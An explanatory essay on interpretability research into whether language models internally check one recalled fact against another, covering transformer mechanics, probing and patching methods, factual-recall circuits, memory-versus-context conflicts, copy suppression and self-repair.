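# Whether language models check their internal facts against each other before they answer

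## What it would mean for a model to check one fact against another

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, the network scores every possible next piece of text, a program picks one and appends it, and the network runs again on the longer passage. Training on a huge amount of text leaves factual information in the network's numerical weights, which is why systems such as ChatGPT and Claude can answer questions about history or chemistry without looking anything up. These systems also contradict themselves, for example by giving a date and then, in the next clause, a figure that the date rules out. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside these networks, has begun to produce evidence about where such contradictions come from and what, if anything, counteracts them.

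Suppose a model writes that Ada Lovelace, the English mathematician who published a program for Charles Babbage's unbuilt Analytical Engine, was born in 1815, died in 1852 and lived to 46. The years are right, but the age is wrong. She died at 36, on 27 November 1852, about two weeks before her thirty-seventh birthday. The mistake is clear even without her birthday, because anyone born in 1815 who died in 1852 lived to 36 or 37. What inside the model could have used those two years to reject 46?

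A current model would very probably get the facts about this woman right. That wouldn't prove it had checked them against each other, because a model can produce three facts that fit together without comparing them internally.

### What counts as a check

A model checks one fact against another, in the narrow sense used here, when some part of it has access to both facts, responds to whether they agree, and changes the output as a result. Each condition excludes something that could be mistaken for checking.

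A model's access to the facts depends on where they are. In the Lovelace sentence, both years are already in the text when the model has to give the age. If a user asks only "How old was Ada Lovelace when she died?", the model would have to recall both years from its weights and have them available in the same place as the candidate age. This is much harder, even though the facts are the same.

For a model to check one fact against another, its response has to differ depending on whether the facts agree. A component that becomes active whenever a lifespan comes up, whether the stated age is 36 or 46, receives the facts but doesn't compare them. The model doesn't have to work out the right age. It could reject 46 just because 1815 to 1852 is less than forty years. A crude test can miss errors, though. One that looked only at final digits would accept 46, since 36 also ends in 6. There is some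 evidence that models use partial tests. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku confirms that 18+5=23, and reports no clear sign that it first computes the sum and then matches it with the stated answer.

A check also has to be able to change the output. If a disagreement registers somewhere in the network and the model still answers 46, the network contains an error signal, meaning internal activity that distinguishes its wrong answers from its right ones. An error signal could be half of a check, but it can't stop a wrong answer unless it affects the output.

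Now suppose the model writes 36. It may have recalled the age the same way it recalled the years, perhaps because its training text included "died aged 36" in a few hundred biographical sketches. The three facts would then agree because the people who wrote the sketches were describing one life. The network might instead subtract 1815 from 1852, but it would then write 37, which is false but fits the years. In that case the age depends on the years, and there is no independent age to compare with them. Both are cases of consistency without checking, in which outputs agree because they draw on the same source, and nothing compares them. Many of the facts in a printed encyclopedia are consistent in this way.

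A model's answers may agree with each other because it checks its facts or only because its sources were consistent. The difference matters when the sources conflict. Suppose the training text gives a minor Victorian engineer's correct birth and death years on one website and the wrong age at death on another. A model that relies only on its sources' consistency will repeat the mismatch, while a model that checks has some chance of catching it. The reason for the agreement therefore matters even when the sources are consistent and both models' answers look the same.

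### The parts of the network where a check could happen

Nearly all large language models are transformers, so any check has to happen somewhere in a transformer's parts. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Some models split a year into two tokens, but this section treats 1815, 1852 and 46 as one token each, which doesn't affect the explanation. At each token's position, the network keeps a long list of numbers, a vector that researchers call the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe it as "a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to". The vector at first encodes little more than which token is at that position. By the last layer, it encodes a prediction of the next token.

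Each layer updates this vector in two steps. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the update of layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream after the previous layer, Attn stands for a group of attention heads, and MLP stands for a multi-layer perceptron. Both steps only add to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the original token's embedding and every component's output. If a component kept the model from answering 46, it did so by adding a vector that lowered the score for 46 or raised the score for 36, or by changing what a later component added.

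An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It computes a score for each earlier position from the vector there and the vector at the current position. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to one and copies a mixture of information in those proportions. An MLP layer applies the same transformation at every position, using only the information already there, and researchers associate it with retrieving stored facts. Either component could compare two facts. Because a head's score depends on two vectors, a head could in principle give a high score to a pair of positions whose contents are consistent. Alternatively, heads could copy both facts to one position, where an MLP layer would compare them.

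After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for each token in the model's vocabulary, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities. One run from the input to the logits is called a forward pass. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Suppose the text so far reads "Ada Lovelace was born in 1815, died in 1852 and lived to", and the logit for 46 is one higher than the logit for 36. A check that lowered the logit for 46 by 1.5 would be enough to make 36 the more probable continuation.

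### The ordering rule

A transformer computes in a fixed order, and this order limits which facts it can check against each other. An activation (any of the numbers the network produces as it runs) at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ can affect only later layers, at position $t$ or after it.

Information does not travel backwards along the text, so the vector at "1852" was complete before any age appeared and cannot encode whether that age is correct. If the sentence began with "lived to 46" and gave the years afterwards, the check would have to catch a wrong death year instead. The order of the layers imposes a second, less obvious limit. When an attention head in layer 12 reads an earlier position, it can read only what layer 11 left there, even though layer 30 has already finished its work on that position. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) states in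 passing that in a standard transformer, the representation at a given layer can draw on past positions only from the layers below it.

A result from a late layer gets back to an early layer when the network outputs a token, which enters the next forward pass at the bottom. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) states that this feedback through the output token is the only way for information to move downward.

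Suppose the network has 40 layers, and at the position of "to" the candidate 46 takes shape in layer 30. Layers 31 to 40 can then fetch the years, compare them with the candidate and lower its score. If the candidate takes shape only in layer 39, just one layer is left to do all of this. A component in layer 12 could not help, even if it were excellent at detecting ages that do not fit lifespans, because it would run before the candidate had formed.

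Once the model has written "46", that token is present from the first layer at the new position, and 1815 and 1852 are still available at their earlier positions. The component in layer 12 can now check the age against the dates. It had no chance of preventing the error, but it has a good chance of correcting it in the text that follows, for instance by making the model add "or rather, 36".

The written token also carries less information than the vector at "to". That vector may have encoded that 36 was a close second, but the token "46" does not. Layers above 30 at the new position can still read the old vector directly, while the layers below would have to recompute that information or work without it.

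A check could therefore happen either inside the forward pass that produces the answer, where it must finish within a limited number of layers, or across several forward passes, with the draft answer written out where every layer can read it. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can use the second route. If it writes "1852 minus 1815 is 37, so 46 cannot be right" and then corrects itself, that counts as a check under the definition above. This check is visible without interpretability tools, although it is still reasonable to test whether the written sentence caused the correction. It is harder to determine what happens when the model gives the age without writing out any reasoning first.

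The rule is a feature of the standard design, and other neural networks need not follow it. Both papers that state the rule present it as a limitation to remove. The earlier one proposes a Feedback Transformer, in which each new position reads memory vectors that sum the representations of all layers at past positions. The component in layer 12 could then read the layer-30 result one token later, even if the model had not yet written that result in its output.

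### How researchers look for a check

Most of the evidence comes from four techniques, which differ a good deal in what they can establish. A fair amount of confusion about what models "know" comes from using the weakest technique to draw conclusions that require the others.

The weakest is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. For the Lovelace case, they would collect thousands of sentences of the same form, half with an age that fits the years and half with one that does not, record the vector at the age token, and train the probe to tell the halves apart. Even 95% accuracy would not establish that the model had detected the errors, for several reasons that Barez and colleagues give. The probe may have learned something that merely correlates with the property. For example, if the wrong ages in the collection tend to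 be higher than the right ones, the probe could separate the halves partly by the size of the number. The information may also be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. Finally, a flexible enough probe may compute the property itself. This is a particular concern here, because a nonlinear probe could do the comparison using a vector that encodes only the two years and the age, in which case the check would happen in the probe rather than in the model.

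The survey credits Hewitt and Liang (2019) with a partial remedy, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. This guards against a probe that would have learned any labels it was given. But a probe only reads activations, so it still cannot show what the network does with them. To find that out, researchers have to change the activations themselves.

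Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another run and measures what happens to the output. The survey defines the effect of a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ as

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde{h}_S$ is the replacement activation and $M$ is some measure of the output. A sensible $M$ here would be the logit of 36 minus the logit of 46. The experimenters could run the sentence with "died in 1862", a year for which 46 would be the correct age, lift out the activation at the year, and insert it into the run with 1852. If the gap between the logits moves towards 46, the age depends on the year. That is real causal evidence. It is still short of a check, because a model that simply subtracts one year from the other would pass the same test.

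Ablation removes a component, or a single direction in the residual stream, to see what depends on it. Experimenters can set a head's output to zero or to its average. They can also take the direction $w$ that a probe has found and delete it from the activation $h$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If the model writes impossible ages more often after researchers remove a component, that component was helping to prevent them. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, because transformers have a lot of redundancy and another component may have taken over. Kamath and colleagues suspect this happened in their own data. They had to intervene on many attention heads at once to change one of the model's predictions, but they needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads so that none could compensate.

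Steering works in the opposite direction. Experimenters add a chosen vector to the model's activations and observe how the output changes. The vector is often the difference between the average activations over two sets of examples. If one set contains consistent sentences and the other inconsistent ones, the difference is a candidate direction for "these facts clash". If adding it to a correct sentence makes the model output a retraction of the 36, the direction influences the output. But Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector found in one model or task may fail in another, and that adding a vector may work through a pathway the network does not normally use.

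This work aims to find circuits, the sets of components and connections that causally produce given behaviours. If a model checks one fact against another, the check would be a circuit that takes the two facts as input and changes the logits. According to the survey, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, so even a well-supported circuit usually leaves part of the behaviour unexplained.

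### Three views of what happens

Researchers have offered three broad pictures of how a model's facts relate to one another.

On the separate-recall view, a model retrieves each fact by its own route, and nothing guarantees that the results agree. Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, compared a model that contradicts itself to a book that favors pizza on page five and pasta on page 17. If someone asks what the book really thinks, the only answer is "It's a book!" He made the comparison in an interview with MIT Technology Review, which The Decoder quotes in *AI models don't have a unified "self"*. On this view, the model would have recalled Lovelace's years and her age separately.

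On the shared-format view, facts pass through a common internal encoding that many parts of the network can read and write, so it would at least be possible to compare the years with the age. Gurnee and colleagues make the main case for this view.

On the self-evaluation view, the model produces internal activity that tracks whether its answer is likely to be right. This activity would indicate some doubt about the 46, whether or not the model expressed that doubt in its output.

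The researchers behind these views overlap. Batson, who supplied the book, is also an author of the main paper for the shared format. He and Gurnee both worked on the Kamath study, which comes from the line of research behind the pizza remark and which found attention heads that respond to whether a noun and a colour match, such as "banana" and "yellow". So separate recall cannot mean that a model never compares anything. The views also concern somewhat different things: how a model retrieves its facts, what form they take once retrieved, and what happens to an answer as the model produces it. A single model could retrieve Lovelace's age and her dates by separate routes, convert both into a common format a few layers too late to compare them, and still register that something was wrong with 46.

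## How a recalled fact becomes the next word

A model has to recall two facts before it can compare them, and researchers know a fair amount about how a model recalls one. They mostly study short prompts that name a subject and a relation and stop just before the attribute. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the subject is the Colosseum, the relation is being in a country, and the missing attribute is Italy.

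In the usual account, early MLP layers add a lot of information about the subject to the residual stream at the last token of its name. Attention heads then bring information about the relation to the last position of the prompt, the word "of". Finally, heads in later layers read the subject's position, pick out the attribute that fits the relation, and write it to the last position, which gives "Italy" a high score.

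The vector at "Colosseum" cannot depend on the later words "in the country of", so the MLP layers add many attributes there, whichever one is needed to complete the prompt. That one vector therefore encodes several facts about the Colosseum, but this alone doesn't mean that the model compares them.

### Damaging a fact and repairing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, identified the role of the subject's position using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) three times on each prompt. In the clean run, they gave the model "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completed with "Seattle", and stored every activation. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the input vectors for the subject's name, which made "Seattle" less likely. In the third run, they added the same noise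 but restored one activation from the clean run, at one layer and one position, and let the rest of the computation continue.

If $P$ is the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*$ its probability in the corrupted run and $P_{*,h}$ its probability after they restored activation $h$, then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer-15 vector at the last token of the subject brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. When the researchers restored only one component's output at that position, MLP layers brought back up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. When they held the MLP layers in their corrupted state, restoring a vector in the lowest layers brought back little of the loss, so recall must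 have depended on how the MLP layers above processed the subject's name.

The researchers went on to edit facts directly. They treated a weight matrix $W$ in one MLP layer as a lookup table in which a vector for the subject is the key and a vector encoding its properties is the value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they looked for a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that satisfies

$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

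where $K$ and $V$ hold the existing keys and values, and $k_*$ and $v_*$ are the new pair. In a test with 10,000 records, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. The formula asks for every other stored pair to change as little as possible, even where the edit makes another fact false, which matters for the separate-recall view.

A successful edit is weaker evidence of where a fact is stored than it seems, because Hase and colleagues (2023) showed that researchers can also change a fact by editing weights somewhere other than where tracing had located it. The tracing result holds up better, but it shows only that the subject's position matters, not how "Seattle" gets from there to the end of the prompt.

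### Following the fact to the end of the prompt

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced that route by blocking attention between positions in the prompt. They used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and a similar number for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Over a few layers at a time, they stopped the last position from attending to the subject or to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the relation reduced it by 35 to 45%, with the effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

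To see what information the vector at the subject's last token holds, Geva and colleagues converted it into scores for every token in the vocabulary, took the top 50, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers, nearly half did. Removing the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers cut that share by about 88%, while removing attention cut it by less than 30%.

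Their examples also show that the contents are mixed. For Iron Man, the top tokens included Marvel, Ultron and Stark. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, they included Indonesia and Jakarta, but also Thailand and Bangkok. The conversion to tokens is approximate, and a token is an association rather than a claim, so this doesn't mean that the model encoded a claim that Sukarno belonged to two countries. Still, if something in those 40 layers was removing associations that didn't fit together, it hadn't removed Thailand and Bangkok.

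When the attention heads extracted an answer, the right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector but first in what the attention layer wrote to the last position. So the heads select an attribute rather than just passing on the most prominent one. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer ranked the final answer first in 68.2% of prompts, and at least one MLP layer did so in 31.3%.

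What does the selection consist of? For some relations, it comes close to a single matrix multiplication. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximated everything the network does between the subject's vector $\mathbf{s}$ and the final prediction with

$$\mathrm{LRE}(\mathbf{s}) = \beta W_r \mathbf{s} + b_r$$

Here $W_r$ and $b_r$ are a matrix and a vector for the relation $r$, and $\beta$ is a constant that corrects the size of the result. They estimated $W_r$ and $b_r$ from eight examples, by measuring how small changes in $\mathbf{s}$ affected the output, and tested the formula on new subjects. For "plays the instrument", the formula should turn the vector for Miles Davis into "trumpet" and Cat Stevens's into "guitar". The formula worked for a majority of subjects in 48% of the 47 relations they tested. For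 others, such as who runs a company, the model often gave the right answer but the formula didn't.

Suppose that Ada Lovelace's birth year and her age at death were both linear relations. The network would apply one matrix to her vector to get 1815 and another to get 36, and neither calculation would use the other's result. The answers would agree if training had fitted both matrices to true facts, even though the network hadn't checked one against the other. Whether the network checks facts when the formula doesn't fit the relation is still an open question, because a more complicated computation could include a comparison.

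### Recall as addition

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) measured what individual components contribute to an answer. The final vector is the sum of the components' outputs, apart from a rescaling step, so they could pass each output through the final matrix separately to see how much it raised or lowered each token's logit. They found several kinds of contribution in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters.

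Some attention heads, called subject heads, read mainly the subject and extract facts about it, often regardless of the question. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of these heads still raises the score for "basketball". Relation heads read mainly the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, such as many different countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. MLP layers at the last position also raise the scores of many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

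To see how these contributions produce an answer, suppose a model is completing "The Colosseum is in the country of" and only three next tokens are possible. Each contribution is a number added to a token's logit.

| | Italy | France | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes from the subject | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Votes from the relation | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Probability | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The probability of Italy is $e^5/(e^5+e^2+e^3)$, or about 0.84. Italy would tie with Rome at 0.49 if only the subject contributed, and with France at 0.47 if only the relation did. Italy is the most likely token because it is the only one whose score is raised by both.

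Addition therefore favours an answer that several sources support, which will prevent some mistakes. But no term in the sum depends on whether two facts agree. Suppose faulty training text had given France four votes from the subject instead of none. The sums would be 5, 6 and 3, and the model would answer France with a probability of 0.71. Rome would still have its three votes, but they would not reduce the votes for France, even though the Colosseum can't be in both places.

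A check would need an extra term that depended on both facts together. For example, it could take two votes from France whenever the network encoded both France and Rome as places for the same building. The sums would then be 5, 4 and 3, and Italy would come first, with a probability of 0.67. A component that added votes to Italy whenever "Rome" was present could also correct the answer, but that wouldn't be a check, because it would add them whether or not France was in the lead.

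The tokens compete in one sense, since their probabilities have to sum to one, so one token can lower another's probability without contradicting it. In the original example, Rome has a probability of 0.11, most of which would otherwise have gone to Italy, although the Colosseum is in both.

Chughtai and colleagues suggest that training produces this arrangement because adding up several simple signals is easier to learn than one long chain of steps. In their example, a network that has to recognise multiples of 6 could add 1 for numbers divisible by 2, add 1 for numbers divisible by 3, and subtract 1.5 from every total. The network accepts numbers with a positive total, such as 12 (0.5), and rejects those with a negative total, such as 9 (−0.5). Neither divisibility test is enough by itself, but the network can run each one without using the other's result.

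The additive account is limited as evidence against checking because it measures what each component adds directly to the logits, and a component could in principle have made a comparison before adding anything. Subject heads sometimes depend on the relation indirectly, through where they attend, and preliminary results suggested that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject. The choice of prompts is also a limitation. Geva and colleagues and Hernandez and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, and Chughtai and colleagues kept those with the right answer among the ten highest logits. A check that operates only when recall is going wrong could easily be missing from such data.

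### What newer studies confirm and revise

The older experiments used models that are now small and dated. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) applies the same kind of intervention to several model families. It confirms that early MLP layers matter most in GPT-type models, but finds that models based on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, rely more on attention for recall. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* gives some theoretical reason to expect this difference. It proves that a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP can answer every question in a synthetic recall task if either part has enough parameters for the number of facts, so training could put the facts in either part or both.

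Recall may also not follow a neat sequence of layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process an entity's vector before the model can produce a given attribute. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, these sets often skipped layers, and recall was redundant. This fits the broad idea that a network builds up an entity's vector and then extracts an attribute from it, but not the idea that each fact has one location and one route. Redundant routes would give a model two versions of the same fact to compare, but they would be just as useful if the network added their results together without comparing them.

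*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) makes it harder to say that any of these components are specialized for recall. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five models. At the level of whole attention heads and MLP layers, a task's circuit was stable across examples, with 88.6% of the median example's circuit coming from a common core. But with the same extraction method, removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but hardly any of their neurons recurred across examples. None of the six tasks is a plain recall prompt, so these results don't refute the recall studies. However, the finding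 that early MLP layers matter for recall may partly reflect their importance to nearly every task.

### When the text contradicts what the model learned

So far the model has only had to answer one question from memory. If the prompt also contains a false answer to that question, the model has two incompatible answers available, and something like a check should be easiest to find in this case.

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Pairing every country with every wrong capital gave 62,992 prompts. The models named either the remembered capital or the one in the prompt at least 80% of the time. Their choice between the two depended partly on how often the country and the false capital appeared in the training text.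 That frequency affects how strongly a model has learned a name, but it is unrelated to whether Warsaw and London can both be the capital of Poland.

However, a model that answers "London" may still have registered the conflict. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt is ambiguous. A person might also say London, assuming the question was about the sentence they had just read.

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu and colleagues (2024) looked for the components that determine whether a model gives the true answer or repeats a false one from the prompt. A typical prompt was "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". They found a few attention heads that favoured the true answer. These heads lower the score of a word they attend to, and increasing their attention to the false word raised the share of true answers to about 50% in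 both GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B.

They took this to mean that the heads suppress the false word in favour of the fact. If the heads did this *because* the word was false, that would be very close to a check.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* by replacing the false word with the true one. The prompt now stated that the official language of Australia is English, then asked for the language again. Heads that target falsehoods should not suppress "English". But the more the researchers strengthened the heads, the less often the models gave the true answer. At ten times the normal attention, both models gave it less than 70% of the time. Pythia-6.9B mostly wrote "the" or "also" instead. The heads were suppressing repeated words, whether or not they were true.

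Although a head at ten times its normal strength may not behave as it normally does, the other results from Campregher and colleagues support the same conclusion. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name already contained the right answer, as "Bank of England" contains "England". With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the right answer in 71% of these prompts and in only 23% of the rest. In 45% of the rest, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one. Weakening the false word led GPT-2 to give whichever word had the next highest score, often one it could copy from somewhere else, and did not promote the fact itself.

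The wording of the prompt also strongly affected the answers. With no intervention, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 412 of 10,000 prompts in the original form. When the false statement began "Consider Australia. It..." and the second sentence kept its old form, the number rose to 2,186. When both sentences began with "Many people know", the number fell to 10. All three versions used the same false claims and contradicted the same facts. They differed in how closely the second sentence repeated the pattern of the first, which changed how strongly the model tended to copy.

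Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the original findings on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found that heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B. Even within Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found a head that favoured the false answer to questions about locations and the true answer to questions about languages. A procedure built around two or three "factual" heads may therefore not transfer to a different model or even a different topic.

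*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compares how 31 models respond to a single false sentence and to a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborates the same claim. In every model, the passage made the false answer more probable than the single sentence did, by a median of 0.19 and by as much as 0.57. A longer passage gives a model more statements to compare with what it has learned, so a model that checked them might have become more resistant. But people also find detailed accounts more convincing, and the experiment can't distinguish a lack of checking from a similar effect of detail on models. Overall, the evidence on conflicts between memory and text fits a process in which the stronger answer wins, and none of it requires a component that compares the contents of the two answers.

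### A head that lowers repeated words

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) had already studied one of the GPT-2 heads in these experiments and found, across several datasets, that it works against copying in general. Many transformers contain induction heads, which continue a pattern that has occurred before. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again, an induction head raises the score for "Lovelace". The head studied in *Copy Suppression* tends to lower the score of a word that other components are about to copy.

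This is closer to a comparison than anything in the additive account because it relates a word in the text to a word the model is about to produce, but it depends only on whether the two words are the same. Suppose the text says that Lovelace lived to 46 and the model is about to repeat the number. The head would lower the score for 46, which might look like correcting an error, but it would also lower the score for the correct age, 36, if the text had given that instead. The head doesn't use her birth and death years, 1815 and 1852, so it wouldn't help a model that had written both years and a wrong age once, without repeating anything.

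### Later layers that compensate for missing ones

A network can also restore an answer after researchers damage part of the network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers while a model was recalling facts and found that another layer often compensated. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most probable token. This sounds like error correction, and researchers now call it self-repair, which encourages that reading.

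Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour in several model families when they removed single heads on ordinary training text. The repair was usually incomplete, sometimes overshot, and varied a lot between prompts. They traced part of it to layer normalisation, the rescaling step that divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Suppose removing a head lowers the raw score for Italy from 5 to 4 and also makes the vector 10% smaller. Dividing by the smaller size raises the 4 to about 4.4, so rescaling alone recovers almost half the loss without using any facts.

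They traced another part of this backup behaviour to small sets of neurons that counteract an "erasure" of information. McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression also contributes. A head that lowers a word's score according to how strongly other heads promote it will lower it less if one of those heads is removed. The late MLP layers that McGrath and colleagues describe could have a similar effect. If they always cut the leading score by a fifth, a drop from 5 to 4 before those layers would become a drop from 4 to 3.2 after them, which is 0.8 instead of 1. All of these mechanisms respond to how strong a signal is.

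Researchers don't know why self-repair exists, given that nothing removes heads during ordinary use. Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines the same running prediction. If this is right, later layers respond to the answer formed by earlier ones, which a check inside one forward pass would also require. But the experiments measure repair by how closely the network returns to its original output, which may be wrong. If the intact model would have wrongly said that Lovelace lived to 46, successful self-repair would restore that error.

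## The view that facts are stored and recalled separately

Will Douglas Heaven described the best-known evidence for separate recall in MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2026* (2026). In his account, one part of Claude supplies the fact that bananas are yellow, and another supplies the judgement that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true. If those parts can disagree, a model could call bananas yellow in one answer and deny it in the next.

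Commenting on this finding, Joshua Batson compared such a model to a book whose pages disagree about pizza and pasta. He doesn't think the model has a single opinion that it fails to stick to.

The experiment was narrower than Heaven's description of it. Kamath and colleagues (July 2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to whether the colour of a banana is yellow and whether it is red. They expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question. To test this, they traced its "Yes" and "No" answers back through the model's features, which are directions in its activations that correspond to recognisable concepts such as "banana" or "red".

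They found two sets of attention heads that directly detect whether the colour fits "banana", but no clear evidence of the first step. "Concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and their output leads to "Yes"; "discordance heads" attend when the two clash, and their output leads to "No". Banana and yellow raised the concordance heads' attention score and lowered the discordance heads', while banana and red did the reverse.

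To test this, the researchers left "yellow" in the prompt but weakened a yellow feature and strengthened a red one in the input to these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head could also reverse the answer. Turning a "No" into a "Yes" took stronger steering than the reverse. The researchers suggest that several concordance heads may each test one aspect of a claim, while one discordance head is enough to reject it.

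This is very close to a check, because the heads compare a stated colour with a learned association and the result changes the answer. So the finding behind the book comparison is also some of the better evidence that models compare anything. However, the colour was in the prompt, so the model didn't have to compare two facts it had recalled itself.

The finding might mean that the model stores the colour of bananas twice, once in the weights of the concordance heads and once in another part of the network that it uses for recall. But early MLP layers add many attributes to the vector at a subject's name, and "yellow" may already be among them at "banana". The concordance heads could then be reading the same attribute that other heads would extract if the prompt were "The colour of a banana is". Kamath and colleagues compared how the model accepts a claim with how it rejects one. They didn't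 trace a recall prompt like that, so their experiment doesn't establish the contrast between knowing a fact and confirming it. The Decoder went further and reported that the mechanisms aren't connected, which the experiment doesn't show either. Arithmetic provides more direct evidence of separate mechanisms for producing and validating answers.

### Why training could leave facts unconnected

The view has a better foundation than bananas, which is the way developers train language models. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the usual training objective scores each output independently:

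$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p_{\theta}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $D$ is a collection of inputs $x$ with the outputs $y$ that should follow them. Suppose one page in the training text gives Ada Lovelace's dates as 1815 and 1852, and another wrongly gives her age at death as 46. Training on the first page adjusts the weights to make 1852 more probable in that page's context, and training on the second does the same for 46. A model that learns both does well on both terms of the sum, and no term penalizes it for learning an age that contradicts the dates. Training that rewards good responses usually has the same gap, because it rewards each response separately.

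Pres and colleagues propose an additional term that scores outputs together. For two related inputs, they want the model to produce outputs that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x_1),\; y_2 \sim p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x_2)}\big[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\big]$$

where $\phi$ could be 0 if the two outputs are consistent and −1 if they contradict each other. A model that gave contradictory answers to a pair of questions 30% of the time would score −0.3. If Lovelace's dates and age were such a pair, the contradiction would finally cost the model something.

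But this argument shows only that training allows facts to remain unconnected. All the terms in the ordinary objective adjust the same weights, and a network may learn to reuse one piece of information because that is easier than learning it many times. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency can emerge from the ordinary objective if the data are regular and varied enough. Their remedy wouldn't necessarily make a model check its facts either. The comparison in $\phi$ takes place during training, so the trained model could still store two facts separately and not compare them when it answers, even though they now agree.

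### The same question in different words

If a model recalled each fact from a single place, rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested this on BERT, an early Google model that fills gaps in sentences, and several related models. For example, a model might have to complete both "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" with the name of a television network. They collected 328 such sentence patterns for 38 relations. For the 31 relations that allow only one right answer per subject, they counted how many pairs of wordings produced the same answer. They also limited each model to answers of the right kind, which made the task easier.

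BERT-large gave the same answer to both wordings in 61.1% of the pairs, and no other model tested did better. Agreement can be about this low even when most wordings produce the same answer. Eight wordings make 28 pairs, so if six wordings produced "Showtime" and two produced "HBO", 16 pairs would agree, or 57%.

The accuracy figures are more informative about the separate-recall view. BERT-large gave the right answer to at least one wording for 65.7% of the facts, but to every wording for only 29.5%. So for roughly a third of the facts, the network held the information, but some wordings failed to retrieve it. We would expect this if different wordings led to different pages of Batson's book.

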